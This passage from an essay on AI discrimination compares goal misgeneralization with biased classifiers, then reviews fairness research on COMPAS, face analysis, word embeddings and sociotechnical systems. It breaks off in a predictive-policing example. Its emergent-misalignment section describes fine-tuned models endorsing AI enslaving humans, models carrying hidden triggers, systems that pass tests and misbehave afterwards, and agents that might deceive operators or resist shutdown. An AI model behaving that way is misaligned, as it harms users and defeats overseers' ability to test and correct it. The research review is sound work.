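In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, a program that chooses one action after another, to play the game. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. A computer generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing them, but the coin was always at the right end.

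The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent dodged the enemies as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right. Running past the coin earns nothing, so the reward was correct throughout and this is a generalization failure.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. They contrast it with a failure of capability, where the agent dies or gets stuck. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

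CoinRun and the celebrity photographs have much in common:

| | Celebrity photographs | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers wanted | Tell blond hair from dark | Reach the coin |
| What coincided with it in training | Men nearly always had dark hair | The coin was always at the right-hand end |
| Training cases that broke the coincidence | 1,387 of 162,770 | None |
| What exposes the learned rule | New photographs of blond men | A coin somewhere else |
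| What helped | Worst-group training with strong regularization | Random coin positions in 2% of training levels |

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can resemble a classifier's reliance on an unreliable feature, because the agent and the classifier both behave competently on familiar cases and fail on unfamiliar ones. They expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the real one. Going right is easier to learn than finding a coin, much as a diploma is easier to spot than skill.

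Overall scores hide the problem in both cases. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a player can run into a coin without looking for it. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at staying alive.

More varied training fixed the agent more easily than it fixed the classifiers. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement once 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The rare groups in the photographs made up about 1% of the examples, not much less, but classifiers given standard training still did poorly on them. The comparison can't prove much, because a game and a set of photographs are so different, but it suggests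 that a few counterexamples do not always help.

### Emergent misalignment

The agent and the classifiers failed on cases quite close to those they had trained on, but language models can fail on cases much further from their training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an effect they first reported in February 2025 and named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or warning.

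After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, and its behavior also changed in ways unrelated to programming. The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o score the answers for harm. The original model never gave a misaligned answer, but the fine-tuned model did 20% of the time. It claimed that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. The rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50% with the more capable GPT-4.1 and was close to zero in weaker models.

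Some of the model's answers were prejudiced, such as its praise of Nazi ideology, and one of the eight questions was about gender roles. But the scoring combined every kind of harm into a single number, so we can't tell from the 20% how many of the bad answers were prejudiced. The researchers also selected the eight questions and warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

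Two control models did not change in this way. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned one on secure code and the other on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for a security class. The insecure code alone therefore did not cause the change. They suggest that the original model learned the malicious intent implied by adding flaws to someone's program without telling them, and that this intent carried over to subjects other than programming.

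Emergent misalignment only loosely fits the definition of a generalization failure, because the researchers deliberately rewarded bad behaviour and were surprised only by how far it spread. The finding matters for discrimination because it suggests that different kinds of bad behaviour could be linked inside a model. If they are, prejudice might be accompanied by other dangerous behaviour, and is likely to appear in models that are already dangerous.

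### Whether prejudice comes with other misbehaviour

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested whether models become more prejudiced when their training has nothing to do with prejudice. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 sets of bad examples, such as wrong financial advice and insecure code. None of the sets targeted discrimination. They then measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, using 3,202 test items and leaving out those on the same subject as the training. If a model misbehaved in a share r of its answers before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, they reported

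Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

which is the increase as a fraction of the largest increase possible. A model that went from 20% to 36% would score 0.2.

Discrimination rose in six of the eight models, by an average of 0.17 to 0.70 across the training sets, and hardly changed in the other two. Training on insecure code raised it by an average of 0.18, although the same models gave no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions. A general test for misalignment can therefore miss an increase in discrimination. Domingues and colleagues also found no clear relation between a model's size and its susceptibility, which complicates the claim that more capable models are more susceptible.

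The figure for insecure code is among the less well supported. For the other 12 training sets, the researchers also fine-tuned each model on the same questions with good answers, and those models barely changed. The secure-code control shares less than 5% of its questions with the insecure set, so the comparison is much looser. A model can also score as more discriminatory because it got worse at answering questions, and the model with the largest increase had lost nearly seven points of general ability. The researchers ran each combination only once.

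Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, came closer to the opposite experiment. They fine-tuned four models on about 1,000 examples in which choosing by sex is acceptable, such as selecting animals for breeding, then asked the models about equality between men and women, including fairness at work. Between 0.6% and 3.4% of the answers were misaligned before the training, and between 29.2% and 51.1% were afterwards. Each training example was acceptable on its own, so this is a purer generalization failure than the one in the insecure code experiment.

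The sexism mostly did not spread to other topics. On Betley's eight questions, the four models gave misaligned answers less than 2% of the time. The largest increase was on questions about privacy, where one model went from 2.4% to 8.9%. A model can therefore become very sexist without giving answers that endorse enslaving humanity. However, all four models were small, and Betley and colleagues found that misalignment spreads less in weaker models, so a larger model might have behaved differently.

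Neither team trained a model on discriminatory decisions and then tested whether it would lie or try to gain control. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) gives a reason to run that test. It reports that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not believe makes it misaligned, even when the facts are harmless, and that the effect is stronger the less the model believes them. A firm that fine-tuned a model on its own prejudiced hiring records might be doing something similar, if the model could tell that the rejected applicants were as good as those hired.

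How much such a test is likely to find depends on why misalignment spreads, and researchers disagree about this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) compared the internals of OpenAI models before and after fine-tuning and identified a "toxic persona" feature that largely controls the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a similar structure in a model before it was fine-tuned on bad advice. Blocking the structure during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4%. On this account, many kinds of bad training bring out the same bad character, and prejudice would be part of it. However, the 2026 experiment used only one model, and blocking the structure also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have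 blocked more than a persona.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue for a less unified explanation. They measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions drew more malicious answers after fine-tuning, and the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly found that misalignment transfers more to prompts with the same task as the training data than to prompts with the same subject.

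If Li and colleagues are right, a prejudiced answer is evidence that a model will answer similar questions badly, but little evidence about its other behaviour. The sexist models fit this account well, because choosing between men and women resembles choosing between bulls and cows. The persona account can also explain them, since the breeding examples contained nothing malicious that would have brought out a toxic character. A simple version of the persona account has more difficulty explaining Domingues and colleagues' results. Pairs of models with identical rates of general misalignment often differed widely on particular behaviours, and a single bad character should have made them behave more alike.

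### Systems that have no goals

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that we can learn anything about dangerous AI from a biased classifier. The classifier only gives each CV a score. It has no plan and will not resist being retrained or switched off.

Langosco and colleagues' own definition gives the sceptic some support. They compare two explanations of what a system does: that it is an agent pursuing some reward, or that it is a device carrying out a fixed procedure. They speak of goal misgeneralization only if the system earns little reward and the agent explanation fits its behaviour better, which they write as

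p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

where τ is the sequence of situations and actions, and the two sides are the probabilities of that sequence under each explanation. A character that jumps over three enemies and runs past a coin to the end of the level is easy to describe as wanting to get there. A classifier produces one score at a time, so there is hardly any behaviour for the agent explanation to explain, and most biased classifiers would count as devices.

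The distinction matters because the danger comes from the agent's abilities. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad situations, and that a very capable one might deceive its operators or prevent them from shutting it down. The lift company's model can do harm only through the decisions people hand over to it, though that can be a lot of harm if every lift company buys the same model.

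One reply is that the CoinRun agent does not resist anybody either, yet alignment researchers use it as evidence that a correct reward does not determine what a system will pursue. The classifiers are evidence for the same claim about training, and they work on real photographs rather than in a modified game. Anyone who dismisses them because they are harmless to humanity should dismiss CoinRun too. The reply is a good one, but it only covers the cause. In CoinRun, the agent's skill survives while its goal changes, which cannot happen in a classifier because it has no goal separate from its skill at sorting.

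Emergent misalignment does not close the gap between prejudice and catastrophe. The same model can express Nazi sympathies and talk of enslaving humans, but saying that AI should rule the world is not the same as taking steps to make it happen. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse, non-goal-directed" and treat it as a different phenomenon from goal misgeneralization.

The two kinds of system also differ in how easily people can detect their failures. Every remedy so far depended on somebody exposing the failure, by moving the coin or counting the mistakes on blond men. Such tests work on a classifier because it handles a test the same way as a real case. A system that could recognize a test might pass it and behave differently afterwards. Some models can already pass a test and misbehave later without any plan to deceive. Betley and colleagues made models that were misaligned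 only when a message contained a trigger, such as a certain word, so a test without the trigger would not have revealed the misalignment.

This diagnosis also leaves a great deal of discrimination unexplained. A lender's model might give lower scores to everyone from a poor postcode because people there have repaid fewer loans. If they are still poor next year, the model will predict their defaults as accurately as before. It has generalized correctly to a world in which some groups have less money than others, so more varied data will not teach it a different rule.

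## The case that models reflect an unequal society

Many engineers think that most discrimination by AI systems is like that of the lender's model. They say a model finds the patterns in its data, so if those patterns are unequal, its decisions will be too. On this view, it is a mistake to blame such a model by calling it misaligned, because it is the one component that worked.

People usually express the idea by saying that "the data are biased", which can mean either that the data misrepresent the world, for example by leaving people out, or that they accurately describe an unjust world. Better data would fix the first problem, but in the second case they would only help the model predict the injustice more precisely.

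### Data that leave people out

*Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of face-analysis products, is the best-known evidence of misrepresentation. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one photograph collection that researchers used to test face software and 86.2% of another. They then made a more balanced collection of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and used it to test three commercial products that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's.

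The table gives the share of faces each product got wrong. The last column comes from a second audit, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), for which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested newer versions of the products in August 2018.

| Product | Lighter-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
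| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Buolamwini and Gebru could not see the companies' training data, so they could only infer that it contained too few darker-skinned women. The second audit makes the inference more plausible. Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training photographs, and its error rate on darker-skinned women fell by more than 90%. But it had also improved the classifier, so the new data may not explain the whole improvement. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not examined, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women in the second.

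Accurate data can also leave people out. In the early 2010s Boston offered drivers an app called StreetBump, which detected potholes with a phone's motion sensor and reported their location by GPS. Crawford pointed out in *The Hidden Biases in Big Data* (2013) that poorer and older people were less likely to own smartphones. Suppose two streets have ten potholes each, and forty drivers with the app use the first street while four use the second. The city would receive ten times as many reports from the first street, all of them correct, and send its repair crews there. Boston's officials anticipated this problem and, according to a White House report on big data (2014), gave the app first to the city's road inspectors, who drive through every neighbourhood. StreetBump therefore shows how such a harm could arise, but nobody seems to have documented a street that lost repairs because of the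 app.

Misrepresentation is easy to explain as a generalization failure, since darker-skinned women would be a rare group, like the blond men in Sagawa and colleagues' photographs. Engineers can respond by collecting more photographs or changing how they train the model. Both responses assume that every face has a correct answer and that the product should find it.

### Data that record an unjust world

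In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Training gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. "Nurse" often appears near "she" and "her", so its list is closer to theirs than the list for "engineer" is. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) reports that the embeddings were trained on 840 billion words of web text.

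To measure how strongly a word w is associated with women, Caliskan and colleagues calculated

g(w) = average of cos(w, f) − average of cos(w, m)

where f stands for each of a set of female words, such as "daughter", m for each of a set of male words, and cos is a measure of similarity between two lists. They also divided the result by how much the similarities varied. For 50 occupations, the correlation between this number and the actual share of women in the occupation in the United States was 0.90. Nobody had given the software any employment statistics. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated the test on 62 occupations in the United Kingdom and found a weaker but clear correlation of 0.57.

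A program that has to predict the next word will do better if it learns these associations, because a writer who mentions a nurse is more likely to continue with "her" than with "his". Its developers asked for an accurate model of text and got one. If they dislike the result, the argument goes, they should object to inequality in the labour market rather than to the model.

However, the embeddings do not follow the labour market very closely. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compared the gender associations of occupations in embeddings with the real proportions of men and women in those jobs, and with online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job is. The real proportions accounted for 41% of the variation in the embeddings and the stereotype ratings for 66%. Caliskan and colleagues also found that embeddings place European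 American names closer to pleasant words than they place African American names, an association that can be accurate only as a record of people's attitudes.

Text records what people believe about the world as well as what is true of it. The claim that data accurately record injustice is better supported when the data count outcomes, such as loans repaid or people arrested.

### The dispute over COMPAS

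COMPAS gives a defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. When ProPublica examined the software in 2016, it found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, which the same data also supported.

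Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for two groups with different base rates cannot also have equal error rates. She used ProPublica's records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS had scored in 2013 and 2014. Over the next two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were recorded as reoffending.

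Precision is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend. The detection rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. Suppose a tool's precision and detection rate are both 80% in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
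| Reoffenders the tool flags | 400 | 160 |
| All the people the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| People flagged who do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| All the people who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

A law-abiding person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as a law-abiding person in group B, although a flag means the same in both groups. If p is the base rate, the general rule is

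false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection

The last two factors are the same for A and B. The first is 1 for A and 0.25 for B, which produces the whole difference.

A court could insist on equal false-positive rates, but the tool would then either catch fewer reoffenders or be less precise in one group. To bring group A down to 5% at the same precision, the tool could wrongly flag only 25 people, so it would flag 125 people in total and catch 100 of the 500 reoffenders instead of 400. Or the court could accept the same 20% false-positive rate and 80% detection in both groups. The tool would then flag 160 reoffenders and 160 other people in group B, so only half of its flags there would be right. With the real data, Chouldechova found that matching the false-positive rates at equal precision would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.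 She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ between the groups, and found that even a small difference allowed a much wider range of error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, without needing a cut-off between high and low risk. Let x be the average score of the people in a group who do not reoffend, and y the average score of those who do. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of the whole group equals its base rate, so

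(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

Suppose two groups have the same x and the same y, as equal treatment of people with the same outcome would require here. If their base rates differ, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means the tool predicts everybody perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions cannot all hold even approximately unless prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a panel of human judges.

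This is a much stronger argument for blaming society than the word associations are. Suppose that group A's base rate is higher because its members grew up poorer, went to worse schools and had more trouble finding work after prison. Any honest forecaster would then distribute its errors unequally in one way or another. Engineers could choose a better target, gather more data and retrain the model repeatedly, but the errors would still be unequal for the same mathematical reason. The model has done its task, and the remedy is to change the conditions that make the base rates differ.

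### What the arithmetic leaves open

Some inequality is mathematically unavoidable, but that does not determine who bears it. Northpointe kept the reliability of a high-risk rating roughly equal across groups and let the error rates differ, but another designer could have done the reverse. Chouldechova worked out how this choice can affect time in jail. If a court gave a 12-month jail term to everyone the tool flagged and released everyone else, people in group A in the example above who would never have reoffended would serve an average of 2.4 months, compared with 0.6 months in group B. Someone either judged this better than the alternatives or did not notice that there were any. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's terms, the designer's instructions had a gap that accurate data did not fill.

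Longer criminal records among Black defendants, the usual explanation for the gap in COMPAS's error rates, do not fully account for it. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. When Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the figure fell to 1.72. This does not prove that COMPAS treated race unfairly, because base rates may also differ among defendants who are alike in those respects.

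The base rates may also be inaccurate. Chouldechova acknowledged that records of reoffending include only the people the police caught, and she cites FBI statistics that put clearance rates at 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes. If 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police catch 90% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other, the recorded base rates will be 36% and 24%. A model that learns those rates will score the more heavily policed group as riskier even though both groups reoffend at the same rate, and Chouldechova's formula will then make the unequal error rates look inevitable.

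Arrest is a proxy for crime, much as cost was a proxy for illness in the hospital algorithm. Predictive policing software that learns from arrest records has the same weakness. Obermeyer and colleagues could check costs against blood tests and diagnoses. No comparable measure of undetected crime exists for the defendants in Broward County, so we don't know how much of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects behaviour and how much reflects policing. The impossibility results are mathematically sound, but it is still unsettled whether COMPAS is an example of accurate data about an unjust world.

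### Chatbots and people who are ill

If models get their prejudices from people, they should be prejudiced against the same groups, and to a similar degree. Xi Wang, a doctoral student at Peking University, and two colleagues tested chatbots including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in a 2026 *Nature Health* paper. According to GeekWeek's *ChatGPT dyskryminuje chorych. Konsultacja z AI wiedzie na manowce?*, they collected 61,200 decisions by six models about mental illness, HIV and hepatitis B.

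The researchers first asked the models to rate their agreement with statements, for example that a lack of self-discipline causes mental illness. The models generally endorsed these statements less than people had in earlier surveys. The researchers then gave the models 51 short stories to finish, in English and Chinese. In one, a man named Nick seems ideal for a room in a shared flat, but then mentions his health. The model has to say what the flatmates did after discussing it in private.

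The models were 13 to 17 times more likely to write a bad outcome for a character with a health condition than for a healthy one, according to Qazinform's *AI chatbots may reinforce stigma around mental illness and HIV, study warns*. Human participants were up to 23 times more likely to do so. Both press reports treat this as evidence that models reproduce human prejudice in a weaker form. Because 23 is a maximum, the difference between people and models may be smaller than it looks. The study also used single prompts, whereas people usually have longer conversations with chatbots.

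The story test allows a more charitable reading of the models. Someone who writes that the flatmates turned Nick away may disapprove of them and still think that ending the most likely, which would be a reasonable prediction given how the human participants finished the stories. A chatbot that only predicts prejudice does not harm Nick. It would harm him if a landlord asked it to choose a tenant and the same expectation lowered his ranking, but we cannot tell from the stories whether that would happen. Still, the contrast between the ratings and the stories resembles covert bias, in which a model rejects a prejudice when asked directly but acts on it elsewhere.

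Other studies of stigma only partly support the idea that models reflect society. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave more stigmatizing answers about mental illness when asked in Chinese than in English. That would make sense if models absorbed different attitudes from each language's texts. But models also differ widely within the same language. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025) asked models whether they would, for instance, work closely with or live next door to a person with a given condition. GPT-4o's answers showed stigma 38% of the time, and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 75% of the time. Both models had learned from enormous amounts of text from much the same society, so society alone can't explain the difference. The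 companies' choices of data and post-training could each explain some of it.

### LeCun and Gebru

Two prominent researchers argued about this in public in June 2020. A team at Duke University had released PULSE, software that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. Somebody gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it returned the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the network behind PULSE had learned from photographs of mostly white people, and that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African.

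Timnit Gebru, who then co-led a team at Google on the ethics of AI, answered that she was tired of this framing. "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," she wrote, and she told LeCun to listen to the many scholars who had explained why. LeCun replied that he had never said data were the only cause, and he listed others, including the model's design, the objective it optimizes and how people deploy it. He also argued that bias matters much more in a product than in a research paper.

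By the end, Gebru and LeCun disagreed less about causes than their quarrel suggests. Gebru's complaint was also about which cause engineers mention first. An engineer who says the problem is in the data can leave it to whoever collects the data, and may never ask who will use the system or whether anyone should have built it. LeCun had answered a narrower question, why this particular network produced white faces, and his explanation was a natural answer to it.

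The training photographs were only part of the explanation. PULSE searches the faces that an existing network can generate until it finds one that matches the blurred picture when shrunk to the same size. Many faces match, and the search returns one of them. James Vincent reported in The Verge that the artist Mario Klingemann had used the same network with a different search, which started from various random points, and got more varied faces from the same picture of Obama. The training photographs made white faces easier to find, and the designers of PULSE had chosen a search that stopped at the first match.

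### Models that add to the inequality

Models can exaggerate the proportions in their training data rather than just reproduce them, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) showed in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained a model on roughly 60,000 pictures of 212 activities to describe what is happening in a photograph and who is doing it. In the training pictures, 33% of the people cooking were men, but the model labelled only 16% of the cooks in new pictures as men. Among people serving food or drink, the share of men fell from 40% in the training pictures to 12% in the model's descriptions.

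The exaggeration averaged 5 percentage points across activities that already leaned towards one gender, and 7.2 points across the most lopsided ones. It occurred in slightly under half of the activities.

An ordinary training objective can produce this effect. Suppose a model looks at 100 pictures of cooks, 33 of them men, and can make out the person's gender in half of the pictures. In the other half, its best strategy is to always guess "woman", which is right about two thirds of the time. Guessing "man" a third of the time, to match the proportions, would be right less often. The model therefore labels as men only the 16 or 17 whose gender it can make out. The assumption of one half is made up, but the result happens to be very close to what Zhao and colleagues measured.

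The exaggeration thus arises because training rewarded the model for each correct answer but not for getting the overall proportions right. Zhao and colleagues added a rule that the proportions in the model's descriptions must stay within 5 percentage points of those in the training pictures. This cut the average exaggeration by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. The rule only takes the model back to the proportions in the training pictures, so it would not satisfy someone who objects to those proportions.

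More recent systems show a similar pattern. In a study described in Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine*, clinical text written by the language models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 consistently overrepresented whichever gender has a disease more often. Both models reason at length before they answer, but this did not prevent the stereotyping. By contrast, GeekWeek reports that in the *Nature Health* study, the models with advanced reasoning were less prejudiced than the others.

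Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021) that choices about a model's design also help determine which people bear its errors. For example, developers may compress a model by removing most of its internal connections so that it needs less computing power or can run on a phone. Suppose a model is right about 960 of the 970 people in a common group and 27 of the 30 in a rare one, an accuracy of 98.7%. After compression, it is right about the same number in the common group but only 18 in the rare one. Its overall accuracy has fallen only to 97.8%, which a developer might accept for a much smaller model, but its error rate on the rare group has risen from 10% to 40%.

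Compression tends to reduce accuracy most on rare cases because a model has many redundant ways of recognizing common cases and few of recognizing rare ones. Privacy protection can have the same effect. Some methods cap how much any one person's record can influence the model, and accuracy for people who resemble few others in the data depends most on their own records. Hooker accepted that data matter, but pointed out that developers can rarely label every group that might need protection, so they cannot rely on fixing the data alone. She also argued that blaming the data excuses model designers from considering the consequences of their choices.

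Two findings support her argument. D'Amour and colleagues' language models learned from the same text but stereotyped to different degrees, and Sagawa and colleagues improved their model's results for blond men without adding any photographs. Defenders of the data explanation can rightly reply that these groups were vulnerable only because the data contained so few of them or already linked gender to certain jobs. But the developers could have reduced the harm in these cases without waiting for society to change, so it seems they should be responsible for the part they control.

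Walter Laurito, Jan Kulveit and colleagues found a bias that is even harder to trace to an unequal society. In *AI–AI bias* (PNAS, 2025), they borrowed the design of studies that send employers matched CVs. They asked language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several openly available ones, to choose between two products, two academic papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently tended to choose the item that a language model had described.

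The models may have preferred the machine-written descriptions only because they were better. To check this, the researchers also asked people to choose, and people favoured those descriptions less strongly than the models did. There were few human judges, so the size of the difference is uncertain. People may also have supplied the bias indirectly. The raters who judge a chatbot's answers in post-training may reward a certain polished style, and the model may then favour that style in other text. That would be a flaw in the training signal, though, and data on human prejudice would not have predicted it.

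The bias could still hurt groups that are already disadvantaged. If employers use language models to read applications, a candidate who writes her own CV may lose to an equally qualified candidate who had a chatbot write one, and people who cannot afford the better chatbots, or don't know to use one, will lose more often.

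## The case that discrimination comes from deployment and institutions

Suppose two clinics buy the same software for predicting which patients will miss their appointments. The predictions are accurate, and the software flags Black patients more often than white ones because more of them depend on buses in this town. One clinic phones the flagged patients and offers them a lift. The other books a second patient into each of their slots, so flagged patients who turn up have to wait. Black patients therefore wait more often than white patients at the second clinic, even though it uses the same software as the first. The second clinic could reduce this harm without changing the software by letting patients see the flag and ask staff to remove it.

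Explanations based on a wrong goal, a wrong lesson or unequal data do not account for this difference, because they concern only the model and its training. Many fairness researchers, especially those who work with lawyers and sociologists, therefore study the software, staff, rules and affected people together as a "sociotechnical system".

### Five traps

Programmers learn to define software by its inputs and outputs and to ignore its surroundings. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) criticize their own field for trying to make the software itself fair. They consider this a category error because fairness is a property of "social and legal systems like employment and criminal justice", not of the tools within them. They describe five traps that follow from this mistake.

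The framing trap is to model only part of the system that determines whether the result is fair. Judges receive risk scores as recommendations and follow them inconsistently. Suppose a tool's maker guarantees that it recommends release for Black and white defendants at the same rate, 60%. A judge accepts every recommendation to release a white defendant, overrules a quarter of those for Black defendants, and releases nobody else. She then releases 60% of white defendants but only 45% of Black defendants, even though the tool's recommendations meet the guarantee.

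Researchers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool between social settings as if nothing had changed. Selbst and colleagues mention a well-regarded method that puts a "fair wrapper" around any classifier. Such methods depend on assumptions, for example that two groups are equally likely to have the quality being screened for. That assumption may be good when screening job applicants but would be dangerous when screening men and women for breast cancer.

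The formalism trap is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Under an EEOC guideline, an employer comes under suspicion if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group, and researchers have turned this into a mathematical definition of disparate impact. In court, showing disparate impact is only the first step, and the employer can still defend the practice. A firm that hires 30% of the women who apply and 50% of the men fails the formula but may have acted lawfully, while a firm that hires 45% and 50% passes even if it rejected several women for being women.

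Selbst and colleagues use the term "ripple effect trap" for the failure to consider how a new tool changes the people who use it. Judges might defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous. The score could also change what they think sentencing is for. It measures how likely someone is to reoffend, which matters for keeping dangerous people locked up but matters little for rehabilitation or most other traditional reasons for punishment.

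The solutionism trap is the failure to ask whether a problem needs technology. Courts use software to predict which defendants will fail to appear at a hearing. If people miss hearings because they can't afford travel to court or a day without pay, the software mostly detects poverty, and the court might do better to pay their bus fares.

Selbst and colleagues support these warnings with examples but do not measure how often each trap does harm. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) provides some evidence from a child-welfare office. The office introduced a model that identified high-risk cases more accurately than its existing practice, but caseworkers overrode the model more often than was justified, for reasons that researchers were still investigating. As a result, the children did not get the full benefit of the more accurate model.

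The hospital algorithm fits Selbst and colleagues' argument less well. Doctors could also overrule its score, but they left the disparity almost intact, whereas changing what the model predicted removed most of it. Fairness may be a property of the whole system, but one component caused most of the unfairness in this case.

### Accidents and misuse

The same argument applies to AI safety more generally. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), an influential paper, sorts accidents by where the technical design process went wrong. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared these categories with real accidents.

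In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Reporters focused on the software, which had not identified a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber was testing the car because it expected the software to make mistakes, and it employed a human operator to catch them, but she was looking at her phone. Managers could have checked recordings of operators but rarely did, and federal investigators criticized the company's "inadequate safety culture". Either a better reward function or closer monitoring of operators might have prevented the death.

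Raji and Dobbe found similar causes in a fatal Tesla crash, where the driver relied too much on the car's Autopilot. They conclude that investigators hardly ever attribute such failures to a technical malfunction alone. None of their cases involves discrimination, and they can't show how common the pattern is, because there are only a handful and they were chosen to match the categories of one paper. Their method is still useful for studying discrimination, because it starts from the harm and works back through everyone who could have prevented it.

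Arvind Narayanan, one of the three researchers behind the study of word embeddings, and Sayash Kapoor made a broader version of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. Their example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link. The email may only tell an employee to read a document before an urgent deadline. The harm is in the document, which the model that wrote the email never receives. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, for example in email scanners.

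Narayanan and Kapoor say that their essay is mainly about misuse and that its argument applies to bias "though less strongly". Hiring software shows why. A model that summarizes CVs has no information about whether a recruiter will use the summary to reject somebody, so the harm depends partly on the recruiter. But if the model writes less flattering summaries for applicants with African American names, it will do so for every recruiter. Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Measures against discrimination by treatment, which researchers can test for directly on the model, often belong in the model.

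### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where police should patrol. Suppose a city has two areas of equal size. A patrol comes across a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B, and every crime it comes across leads to an arrest. The software splits 1,000 patrols evenly between the areas in the first week, then divides them each week in proportion to the previous week's arrests.

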